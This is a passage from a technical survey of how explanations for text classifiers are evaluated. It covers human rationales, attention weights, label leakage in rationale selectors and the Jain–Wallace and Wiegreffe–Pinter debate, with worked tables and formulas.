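A low score is just as ambiguous. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, point out that the explanation method may be poor, the model may be inaccurate, or the model may reason differently from people. One model in ERASER may be an example of the last case. It first selects words and then classifies the review from those words alone, so we at least know which words the classifier received. Trained without human rationales, it classified film reviews with an F1 of 0.92, but its selections had a token F1 of only 0.32 against the human marks.

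The problem is worst when the classifier is wrong. Suppose it labels a positive review negative because of the word "war" in the plot summary. Faithful weights would highlight "war", but someone justifying the correct label would mark the praise, so weights that explain the mistake well would score poorly. Brandl and Eberle avoid this by asking for rationales only after correct answers, which leaves out the predictions that most need explaining.

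When a model is simple enough for people to understand, such as a linear classifier with ten words, they would check the word weights against its coefficients, not against the words a reader would mark. Agreement with the marked words can, however, be indirect evidence that the weights pick out words the classifier uses. If only the marked words carried information about the label, an accurate classifier would have to use at least some of them. Zaidan and colleagues' experiment suggests that film reviews don't meet this condition, though an artificial dataset could.

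Human rationales may not be faithful to people's own decisions either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for their choices after experimenters had secretly switched the outcomes. Annotators also often receive the label first and then look for words to support it, as they did in half of Zaidan and colleagues' 100 shared reviews. Their justifications are a reasonable standard for plausibility but don't show how anyone reached a verdict.

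Some current work accepts the argument and looks for a reference other than annotators' highlights. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a truly faithful explanation as unavailable. For one style of explanation, it substitutes the single word that most influences the model's prediction, so the reference comes from the model's behaviour.

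### When plausible words are the goal

Plausibility can still be the right thing to measure. A news site that prints five keywords above each article needs words that readers think fit the article, and it doesn't matter whether a classifier relied on them. If Lyu and Liu had offered their forty news words as keywords, agreement with editors would have been a fair test. The weights would then need to be compared with tf-idf or a prompted language model, since a keyword system has no special reason to use a classifier's weights.

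Training can also make a model's explanations more plausible. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) compares ordinary attention with attention trained on human rationales, and crowdworkers judged that the attention trained on rationales gave better support for the model's decisions. This training is useful for showing readers good supporting passages. But once a model has learned to match the words people highlight, its agreement with them is no longer evidence that it found those words independently.

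Presenting plausible words as the model's reasons can be dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the model made the prediction. An odd-looking explanation might be safer for that judge.

### What people can do with the highlights

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested whether highlights help people with three tasks. They trained convolutional networks on Amazon reviews and on abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics and physics. Nine methods, two of them random, selected up to three words or short phrases per explanation. Each task used 100 texts from each dataset, half of which the network had misclassified. 488 people took part. A correct answer earned 1 point if the person was confident and 0.5 if they were unsure, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. The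 table compares LIME with random words.

| Task | Reviews, random | Reviews, LIME | Abstracts, random | Abstracts, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two networks | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0.03 |
| Guess the predicted class from the highlights alone | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Find the true class when the network is unsure | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

LIME did very well on the second task, even for texts that the network had misclassified (0.64 on both datasets). Its words therefore indicated the class that the network chose, not just the true class. This doesn't prove that LIME's explanations are faithful to the network, because words picked from a sentiment dictionary to match the prediction would also do well on the reviews.

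On the first task, no method clearly beat random words for Amazon reviews. Most workers in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment chose correctly in a similar task, but their worse classifier relied on message headers, which are easy to recognize as wrong. The weaker network for Amazon reviews had stopped training too early, and its highlights may have contained nothing as obviously wrong. On the abstracts, phrases chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards through the network, scored 0.12. Participants told the researchers that they sometimes marked down highlights that ran past the end of a sentence, which has little to do with the quality of the network.

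In the third task, people saw the predicted class, the highlights for and against it, and the probabilities, but not the text. They tended to accept the network's prediction. For Amazon reviews, every method scored about 0.5 or 0.6 when the prediction was right and between −0.40 and −0.55 when it was wrong.

Even a clear improvement on such a task wouldn't show that the highlights were faithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example, a system highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights never reflect which words the model used.

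Studies with users are rare, though the 0.7% share that Suh and colleagues report depends on how they counted. They searched 18,254 papers for phrases such as "user evaluation", which left 253. Three people assessed each of these and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the other 237, 128 (54%) had tested an explanation method on people. Suh and colleagues got 0.7% by dividing 128 by all 18,254 papers, which assumes that none of the roughly 18,000 unassessed papers had a user study.

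Suh and colleagues also did not count comparison with human annotations as validation, so a paper with excellent ERASER agreement scores and no other human evaluation would count as unvalidated. That rule is fair for a claim that highlights help people understand a classifier, because the annotators marked the texts without seeing the highlights.

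## Do the weights carry information about the label?

Annotators' highlights show which words people consider informative. Researchers can test whether words actually are informative by checking how well they predict the label. Sheikh and colleagues ran two such experiments on NBOW2, their model with one fixed weight per vocabulary word, and concluded that its weights are "themselves informative".

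### NBOW2's weights in another classifier

One experiment used the trained model's word weights as input to a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that learns its own coefficient for every word. Each word's input value was its NBOW2 weight if it occurred in the review and zero if it didn't. The table shows the accuracy in per cent. The figures for the other two weightings come from earlier papers.

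| Value of each word in the review | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|
| tf-idf | 88.6 | 77.1 |
| NBOW2 weight | 88.3 | 76.3 |
| Same value for every word | 87.8 | – |

The gap between tf-idf and NBOW2 on IMDB is 75 of the 25,000 test reviews. On MR it is 8 or 9 of the 1,066 sentences in each test fold, or about 85 over all ten folds. NBOW2's weights are therefore nearly as good as tf-idf for this purpose. But tf-idf doesn't use the labels, so matching it can't show that a set of weights carries information about them.

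The SVM also depends very little on the weights. If $\alpha_w$ is the NBOW2 weight and $\beta_w$ the SVM's coefficient, a word adds $\beta_w \alpha_w$ to the score, so the SVM can offset a small weight with a large coefficient. The weights matter only because training penalises large coefficients. To add 1.8 to the score, a word with weight 0.9 needs a coefficient of 2, which gives a squared penalty of 4, while a word with weight 0.1 needs a coefficient of 18, which gives a penalty of 324. Good weights therefore reduce the penalty for relying on useful words, but the SVM can mostly learn which words are useful from the 25,000 training reviews. Giving every word the same value lowers accuracy on IMDB by only half a point (125 reviews), and differences in data preparation could explain some of that.

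A useful control would be to shuffle NBOW2's weights among the vocabulary words and train the SVM again. If accuracy barely fell, we could learn almost nothing about the weights from the original experiment.

### The same weights inside the model

Sheikh and colleagues based their conclusion on the other experiment, in which they replaced NBOW2's learned weights with fixed tf-idf weights and trained the rest of the model. They also compared NBOW2 with the plain average of word vectors.

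| Weights inside the model | IMDB | MR | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (NBOW2) | 89.1 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| Fixed tf-idf | 87.6 | 79.4 | – |
| None (plain average) | 89.0 | 79.0 | 83.2 |

Learned weights classify 375 more reviews correctly than tf-idf on IMDB and about 117 more sentences on MR. But on IMDB, tf-idf classifies 350 fewer reviews correctly than using no weights, so nearly all of the learned weights' advantage there comes from tf-idf lowering accuracy.

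Compared with the plain average, which is the better baseline, learned weights classify 25 more reviews correctly on IMDB, about 160 more sentences on MR and 15 more of the 7,528 messages on 20 Newsgroups. The IMDB gain would be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed on no more than about 160 of the 25,000 reviews, and they almost certainly disagreed on more. The MR gain is too large to be explained by the choice of test sentences, but the figure for the plain average comes from an earlier paper, so differences in training may have contributed. When both models started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, learned weights raised accuracy by 2.0 points on MR but lowered it by 0.2 on IMDB and 0.5 on 20 Newsgroups. Learned weights seem to help with single sentences but not with longer texts.

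Even a reliable gain would be hard to interpret, because the plain average can make exactly the same predictions as NBOW2. It only needs to use the word vectors

$$u_w = \alpha_w v_w,$$

which are short for unimportant words and long for important ones. Learned weights change how training proceeds but not which classifiers the model can represent. The tie on IMDB therefore doesn't mean that the weights are poor, since the plain average may have learned similar weights and stored them in the lengths of its vectors. For the same reason, the gain on MR doesn't mean that the weights are good.

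### Lyu and Liu's argument from accuracy

Lyu and Liu also infer that their model's weights are good because its accuracy is good. They write that using the patterns their filters find in neighbouring words as weights "is critical for improvement". They support this with a version of the model that lacks the tensor layer, the part that mixes the forward and backward states.

| Model | MR | AG News |
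|---|---|---|
| Full model | 82.03 | 93.05 |
| Without the tensor layer | 81.80 | 92.54 |
| Recurrent network with a plain average | 80.61 | 92.41 |

The top two rows use the same kind of weights, so the difference between them (about 25 sentences on MR) reflects only the tensor layer. The weights differ between the middle and bottom rows, where the gap is about 127 sentences on MR but only 10 of 7,600 articles on AG News, the dataset used for the list of forty important words. The middle version also beat the plain average on the other four datasets, by 0.39 to 1.42 points, so something in the design probably helps.

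The missing control is Lyu and Liu's own model with equal weights, trained and tuned in the same way. Equal weights would make its 5 to 30 averages identical, so the control would amount to a recurrent network with a plain average. The network in the bottom row comes close, but Lyu and Liu don't say whether it had the same hidden state size or the same safeguards against overfitting. They also chose the best settings for their own model from ranges that allow at least 60 combinations. Such controls are feasible, since Yang and colleagues tested an equal-weight version of their network, and Wiegreffe and Pinter later did the same with other classifiers.

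A second control would be needed to tell whether the improvement comes from good weights or from having several averages. In this control, one set of weights would always favour the start of the text, another the middle and another the end. These weights would ignore the words, but the output layer would still receive several different summaries of the text. If this model matched Lyu and Liu's, the improvement would not depend on picking out informative words.

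### Training a classifier on the selected words

Accuracy would be more telling if the classifier could see only the highly weighted words. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built this restriction into the model. A network called the generator reads the whole text and marks each word with $z_t = 1$ (keep) or $z_t = 0$ (drop). Another network, the encoder, predicts the label $y$ from the kept words alone. Training adjusts both together to minimise the average of

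$$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z, x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the prediction error. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises each kept word, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalises each switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

Lei and colleagues trained the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. The reviews average 145 words, and a small part of the text predicted the ratings almost as well as the full text. On about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence by topic, 96.3% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Choosing a similar number of words by attention weight gave 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate.

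This precision measures whether the selected words are on the right topic, and even "the" counts as correct in a sentence about smell. The evidence that the selected words carry information about the rating is the encoder's low error, and this evidence seems strong because the encoder receives only those words.

### Labels that leak through the selection

The generator, however, has read the whole review, and it can pass on what it learned through its choice of words. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, describe a selector that outputs a full stop when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. Take these two reviews:

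- "The acting is superb, and so is the script."
- "The plot is dull, and so is the cast."

Suppose a good review and a bad review both contain a comma and a full stop. The selector keeps only the full stop from the good review and only the comma from the bad one. If every review contains both marks, half the reviews that contain a full stop are positive, but all the reviews from which the selector chose the full stop are positive. A classifier trained on these selections would label every review correctly, including new ones, even though the selections contain no informative words.

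Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this is a general problem with training the two networks together. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many input positions as classes, the choice of a single position can encode the label. When the objective penalizes each selected position, training favors such a code over selecting informative positions. They demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits, using an existing method that selected one pixel per image. Its classifier identified 96.0% of the digits from that pixel, compared with 97.8% for a classifier given whole images.

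Something similar can happen by accident in text. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a positive beer review from which a model like the one by Lei and colleagues selected only a full stop. They call this example "cherry-picked", so it shows only that such selections occur.

They also ran an experiment in which the generator received no reward for accuracy and kept an essentially random 10% of each review. A classifier trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. One trained on full reviews got only about 58% on the same fragments. This suggests that the fragments contained little sentiment, although a classifier trained on full reviews may also do worse on fragments because they are incomplete. The first classifier was less accurate on new reviews, so much of its 95% accuracy probably came from memorisation.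 Testing on new reviews can reveal memorisation, but not a consistent code such as the full stop and comma.

Leaking the label is less of a concern with NBOW2. If a researcher keeps every word whose weight exceeds a fixed threshold, the same words qualify in every review, so the selection can hardly encode a review's label. Lyu and Liu's weights, however, depend on neighbouring words, so a full stop could have a high weight because "superb" comes just before it.

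### Detecting and preventing leaks

Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which judges selections with a separate classifier that has never seen the selector's choices. This classifier is trained on inputs with each part kept or removed by a coin flip. It can learn what a full stop indicates about the label, but not what a particular selector's choice of the full stop indicates. In the example with the two punctuation marks, the classifier would be right half the time. On the single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. A companion method, REAL-X, trains the selector against the same kind of classifier. Its selections from the digits scored 86.7% under EVAL-X.

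Leaks can be subtler than a punctuation code. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) wrote reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by a sentence that either confirmed the adjectives or told the reader to swap them. They asked the language model Llama 3 for the sentiment towards the film and for all the words it had used to decide. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the closing sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied.

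Puli and colleagues define a selection as leaking if knowing which words the selector chose helps predict the label even after one knows the words themselves. For example, if the closing sentence swaps the adjectives in half the reviews and the two adjectives are independent, someone who sees only that the second adjective is "hollow" can predict a negative view of the film with 75% accuracy. Also knowing that the model chose "hollow" because it describes the film makes the prediction certain.

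Puli and colleagues proved that EVAL-X gives its highest possible score only to selections without leaks. But if selections may contain only a few words, sometimes none can reach that score, and a leaky selection can then score higher than one without leaks. Hsia and colleagues found that simple codes could reach optimal scores in practice, perhaps because a trained evaluator only approximates the ideal one in the proof. Puli and colleagues' score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the choice of words. With a large enough penalty, it ranks every selection without leaks above every leaky one, provided researchers can estimate that information accurately.

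Other remedies change how the two networks learn. In *FR* (2022), the generator and the classifier share one encoder, so they have to extract meaning from the text in the same way. Liu and colleagues add an attacker, a third network that searches negative reviews for words the classifier treats as positive, and positive reviews for words it treats as negative. If the classifier has learned to treat a full stop as positive, the attacker selects full stops from negative reviews, and training then teaches the classifier to treat them as neutral. On ratings of beer appearance, with about 10% of the words selected, this raised the F1 score against human rationales from 48.8 to 57.8. Liu and colleagues prefer this measure because they don't trust accuracy, but the higher score shows that the selections became more plausible, not necessarily more informative.

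### Mutual information as a reference

Counting words in labelled texts avoids leaks altogether, because there is no selector and no classifier. Information gain, also called mutual information, can be written for a label $Y$ and the presence of a word $Z$ as

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z),$$

where the entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$ measures uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows whether the word is present. The table applies it to invented counts from 10,000 reviews, half of them negative.

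| Word | Reviews with the word | Share negative | Bits when present | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 400 | 80% | 0.28 | 0.0116 |
| staid | 10 | 90% | 0.53 | 0.0005 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.0006 |

Mutual information favours common words, but a weight in NBOW2 applies only when its word occurs, so the bits when present are a fairer reference for the weight. But that column ranks "Tuesday" first based on only six reviews. Among 1,000 uninformative words that each appear in six reviews, about 31 would appear in only one class by chance. Recounting in reviews that were not used to choose the words removes most of these chance results.

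A researcher could then check whether highly weighted words carry more information about the label than words ranked highly by tf-idf or frequency. This would test the claim that the weights pick out informative words far more directly than the accuracy comparisons do.

The reference misses information that words carry only in combination. Suppose that four kinds of review are equally common: "good" and "not bad", which are positive, and "bad" and "not good", which are negative. Each of the words "good", "bad" and "not" appears equally often in both classes, so it has zero mutual information with the label, even though the whole phrase determines the label. A high weight on "not" could therefore be right even though the word alone carries no information about the label.

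Selectors avoid this problem by considering sets of words. According to *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025), they usually aim to maximize the selection's mutual information with the label, and use the classifier's error to approximate $H(Y \mid Z)$. As a side effect, according to *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), a selector sometimes picks a signal that merely correlates with the label instead of the intended one. Kathy Bates's name might be such a signal in film reviews.

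### Predictive words that the model ignores

A word can have high mutual information with the label and still play no part in a model's predictions. It may add no information beyond the words the model already uses. If "hong" and "kong" always appear together, for example, a classifier can ignore one of them. The word may also be missing from the model's input. Lyu and Liu replace infrequent words with a single placeholder, so their model receives the same input for "staid" as for any other word below the frequency cut-off.

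Scores can also be high where the input has no information about the task. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that several attribution methods gave higher scores to the watermarked area of images regardless of how the researchers trained the model. The scores seemed to reflect mainly pixel brightness and contrast.

Puli and colleagues distinguish explaining the data, which means finding words that predict the true labels, from explaining a model, which means finding words that predict the model's output. Replacing the true labels with the model's predictions brings mutual information closer to measuring faithfulness, but "kong" would still share information with the predictions of a model that uses only "hong".

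In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) used model outputs in this way on eleven datasets, including IMDB, SST, AG News and 20 Newsgroups. They ranked the positions in each text by attention weight, grouped the hidden states with the same rank across all the texts, and estimated how much information each group contained about the output. They then correlated the groups' ranking by attention with their ranking by information, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The correlation averaged 0.80 for additive attention, which computes its scores with a small neural network, and 0.45 for a version of the attention used in transformers. It was weaker when the attention weights were nearly equal.

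These results show that higher-ranked positions hold more information on average, but the most informative position in a given review may still have a low weight. The measurements also concern hidden states rather than words, so even a perfect correlation would not show which words the classifier uses.

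## Would different weights have led to the same prediction?

Even if positions with large attention weights hold more information about a classifier's output, the output may not depend on those weights. One can test this directly by changing a trained classifier's attention weights, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether its prediction changes.

Jain and Wallace tested this on a film review that contains the words "what a waste of time". Their recurrent classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its heatmap highlighted "waste". They then found other weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the probability was still 0.01. In their view, "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting the words with the most attention is misleading. Researchers still disagree about whether they were right.

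### What Jain and Wallace measured

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance. They ranked the words of each test text by attention weight and again by an attribution score, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. This measure goes through every pair of words and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$). For a text of $n$ words,

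$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the average over the texts in each dataset, with a range where the two classes differed.

| Dataset | Gradients, recurrent model | Gradients, averaging model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
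| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |

The averaging model processes each word separately before attention combines them. Its attention weights agreed fairly well with gradients, but the recurrent model's weights agreed only modestly, and hardly at all on the newsgroup messages. For the recurrent models, gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

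Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to lead to different predictions. In one experiment, they kept a text's hidden states the same, shuffled its attention weights among the positions 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The median change for the "waste" review was 0.006. Many other predictions also barely changed, even when a single word had held a large share of the attention. However, shuffling did change the positive predictions when the task was to detect diabetes from hospital notes, perhaps because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

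In the other experiment they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change the probability by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\alpha') = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha\,\|\,\bar\alpha) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha'\,\|\,\bar\alpha), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

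where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two sets of weights. It is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that share no positions. Jain and Wallace often found adversarial weights close to this maximum.

The limit of 0.01 allows larger changes in the network's score when the classifier is confident. The network computes a score and then converts it into a probability. If a review has a probability of 0.01, its score is −4.6, and any score below −3.9 stays within the limit. If a review has a probability of 0.50, its score is 0 and can move by only 0.04. Adversarial weights are therefore easiest to find for the predictions the classifier is most certain about.

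### Why recurrent networks tolerate new weights

Each hidden state $h_t$ can be written as the average state $m$ of the text plus a deviation $d_t$. Since attention weights sum to 1, the vector that reaches the output layer is

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = m + \sum_t \alpha_t d_t.$$

The weights affect only the second term. If the network has mixed information from the whole review into every position, the deviations are small and almost any weights give the same result.

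*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured how similar the states are using conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean state. Conicity is 1 if all the states point the same way. It was 0.69 on IMDB and 0.77 on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 0.08 and 0.13 for vectors with random directions.

They then trained networks with a penalty on conicity, which reduced it to 0.08 on IMDB and 0.15 on 20 Newsgroups. Shuffling the weights now changed the predictions much more. On Yelp reviews, where punctuation marks make up 11% of the text, their share of attention fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. These results support the view that mixed hidden states are a large part of the problem, because reducing the mixing made the predictions depend more on the weights.

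The penalty lowered accuracy by about one point on IMDB (from 89.5% to 88.5%) and by 2.5 points on 20 Newsgroups. A network that processes each word separately reached 88.3% on IMDB, so the penalty may have removed most of the benefit of using context there. On Yelp, the penalised network was still clearly more accurate than the word-by-word one (95.4% against 92.9%).

Concentrating the attention weights on fewer positions doesn't solve the problem. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) describes experiments by Meister and colleagues with this approach, called sparse attention. The hidden states at those positions still didn't correspond to single words, and the sparse weights agreed less with other importance measures than ordinary weights did.

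### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. The component that computes a classifier's weights is trained together with the rest of the classifier. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and picked new weights for each text separately, so they didn't show that any trained classifier would produce such weights.

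Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments on recurrent classifiers. The table shows F1 scores from three of them. Diabetes and Anaemia are tasks based on hospital notes.

| Classifier and its weights | IMDB | SST | AG News | 20 Newsgroups | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned | 0.902 | 0.831 | 0.964 | 0.942 | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Recurrent, equal | 0.879 | 0.822 | 0.960 | 0.934 | 0.706 | 0.899 |
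| Word by word, equal | 0.863 | 0.812 | – | – | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Word by word, learned | 0.888 | 0.817 | – | – | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Word by word, from recurrent model | 0.905 | 0.824 | – | – | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Word by word, from adversary | 0.700 | 0.592 | – | – | 0.503 | 0.932 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained the recurrent classifier with equal weights. This lowered the score by less than one point on the two news datasets, so they dropped both from the later experiments, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Lyu and Liu's forty news words come from one of these datasets, AG News, although Wiegreffe and Pinter used only its World and Business classes. Their argument for dropping the datasets has a gap, because the classifier with equal weights is a separately trained model. Its success shows that the task doesn't require learned weights, but a classifier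 that has learned such weights may still depend on them.

Next they trained eight classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, the attention weights hardly changed between classifiers, so adversarial weights are unusual there. On hospital notes of patients without diabetes, the weights varied a great deal, so the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found look less remarkable.

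In their third experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from the trained recurrent classifier and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word separately. On all four remaining datasets, the simpler network did better with these weights than with weights it learned itself. They concluded that the weights capture some word importance that isn't specific to one model.

Their last experiment trained adversaries as whole models. A single new classifier $a$ had to imitate the original classifier $b$ on every text while using different weights, by minimising

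$$|\hat y_a - \hat y_b| - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes the adversary's weights further from the original ones. On IMDB, one adversary's weights differed from the original ones by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69. Its probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 score was 0.905, as good as the original's. On SST, an adversary with a divergence of 0.623 changed the probabilities by 0.038, but they already changed by 0.032 when the model was retrained without any pressure on the weights.

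Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore conceded that adversarial weights exist for these classifiers, and that this should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. But they maintained that choosing weights separately for each text makes the weights seem much easier to manipulate than they are.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also imposed the adversaries' weights on the word-by-word network. On IMDB it scored 0.700, far below the 0.863 it reached with equal weights. The results were poor on every dataset except Anaemia, perhaps because the adversary's weights there had stayed closer to the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the poor results as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful that an adversary can't easily replace.

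This is good evidence that ordinary attention weights are useful, but that doesn't make them faithful. The weights could also leak the label, because the recurrent network reads the whole review before setting them. On IMDB, the adversary classified reviews as well as the original did, even though its weights hurt the simpler network's performance. The adversary's hidden states presumably carried the sentiment at positions where the words themselves didn't express it.

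### Must an explanation be the only one?

Jain and Wallace treat alternative weights as rival explanations, and such rivals are almost guaranteed to exist. With two classes, the prediction depends on a single score, which is a weighted average of one value per position:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t r_t.$$

An IMDB review has 179 words on average. Since the weights must sum to 1, 178 of them can vary freely, and only one number, the prediction, has to stay the same. Lyu and Liu's model has even more freedom per word, because its five sets of weights for a 20-word sentence include 95 free weights.

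Finding other weights that give the same score doesn't show that the original weights misdescribe how the model reached it. With its attention weights, the toy sentence "a brilliant but dull film" scored 0.36. Putting 0.09 on "brilliant" (value 4) and 0.91 on "film" (value 0) also gives 0.36. But each position in the toy model holds only its own word, so multiplying the original weights by the values describes exactly how the model reached its score.

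Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly say that attention provides an explanation, not the only one. A review might call a film both "dull" and "dreary", and either word might be enough for a negative verdict. Highlighting only one would give a true but incomplete explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility, but would want the model to highlight every plausible explanation in such a case.

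The disagreement becomes smaller once the claim is specific. A caption can correctly state that the network gave the position of "waste" a large weight, whatever prediction other weights would have produced. But if the caption states that the network classified the review as negative because it attended to "waste", it suggests that attending to something else would have changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace showed that, for this review, attending to something else need not change it.

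But they didn't show that the word "waste" was unimportant, because they kept the hidden states fixed. The state at "was" may already reflect "waste", so deleting "waste" from the review might change the prediction under either set of weights. The two heatmaps conflict only if one reads the weight on a position as the effect of the word at that position.

Wiegreffe and Pinter add that people who want only a plausible justification have no reason to require a unique one. Those people would need to ask readers whether the justification is plausible, which neither paper did. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that uniqueness is a reasonable requirement for people who want to know how inputs lead to predictions.

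### Is a gradient a fair standard?

The high correlations in the averaging models look like proof that attention can work. Part of the agreement is there by construction, however. With the attention weights held fixed and only one word at each position, the gradient score is roughly proportional to

$$g_t \propto \alpha_t\,|r_t|,$$

so the attention weight is one of its factors. Even random weights would correlate with a score that contains them. Leave-one-out scores have the same feature, because removing a word from such a model changes the score by $\alpha_t(r_t - s)/(1-\alpha_t)$.

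In a recurrent model, a word affects the states at many positions, so its gradient combines many attention weights:

$$g_t \propto \Bigl|\sum_j \alpha_j\,\frac{\partial r_j}{\partial x_t}\Bigr|,$$

where $x_t$ is the input entry that switches the word on. The word's own weight is only one of them. The drop from about 0.65 to 0.37 on IMDB therefore confirms that the weights of a recurrent model apply to positions that no longer represent single words. It doesn't show that the weights of the averaging model are especially good.

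Gradients and leave-one-out scores also have faults. If "dull" and "dreary" are each enough for a negative prediction, removing either one changes little, so both get low leave-one-out scores. Attention weights that highlight both words would then differ from those scores and arguably be more informative. Jain and Wallace say that neither measure is the ground truth and that how much correlation a reliable explanation needs is subjective. They still think poor agreement with several measures should make people cautious.

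### Ten words and Kendall's tau

Mohankumar and colleagues object that Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, so differences in the order of the unimportant words can outweigh agreement on the important ones. The next table shows invented attention weights and gradient scores, each scaled to sum to 1, for the sentence "a dull script wastes the fine cast of this film".

| Word | Attention | Gradient |
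|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.400 | 0.380 |
| wastes | 0.300 | 0.320 |
| fine | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| film | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| script | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| cast | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| this | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| a | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| the | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| of | 0.017 | 0.023 |

Two heatmaps of these numbers would look the same. Both columns put "dull", "wastes" and "fine" first, in that order, and give the other seven words almost nothing. Of the 45 pairs of words, the 24 that include at least one of the top three are in the same order in both columns. The other 21 are in opposite orders, so

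$$\tau = \frac{24-21}{45} \approx 0.07.$$

Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the numbers instead of their ranks, is 0.997.

A complete reversal of the last seven words is an extreme case, but in long texts a random order is enough. If two rankings of $n$ words agree perfectly on the top $k$ and order the rest at random, the expected value is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{(n-k)(n-k-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

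The newsgroup messages average 115 words. Perfect agreement on the top five words would give a tau of 0.09, about what Jain and Wallace found. On IMDB they found 0.37, which could come from perfect agreement on the top 37 of 179 words or from weak agreement across the whole review.

Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation instead. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2021) also used it and closely followed the original set-up. The table compares the results for ordinary recurrent classifiers.

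| Dataset | Kendall, 2019 | Pearson, 2020 | Pearson, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | – | 0.82 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Each team trained its own models, so the columns differ in more than the choice of measure. Still, agreement on the newsgroup messages went from almost none to strong, which makes the original figure a poor reason to dismiss attention.

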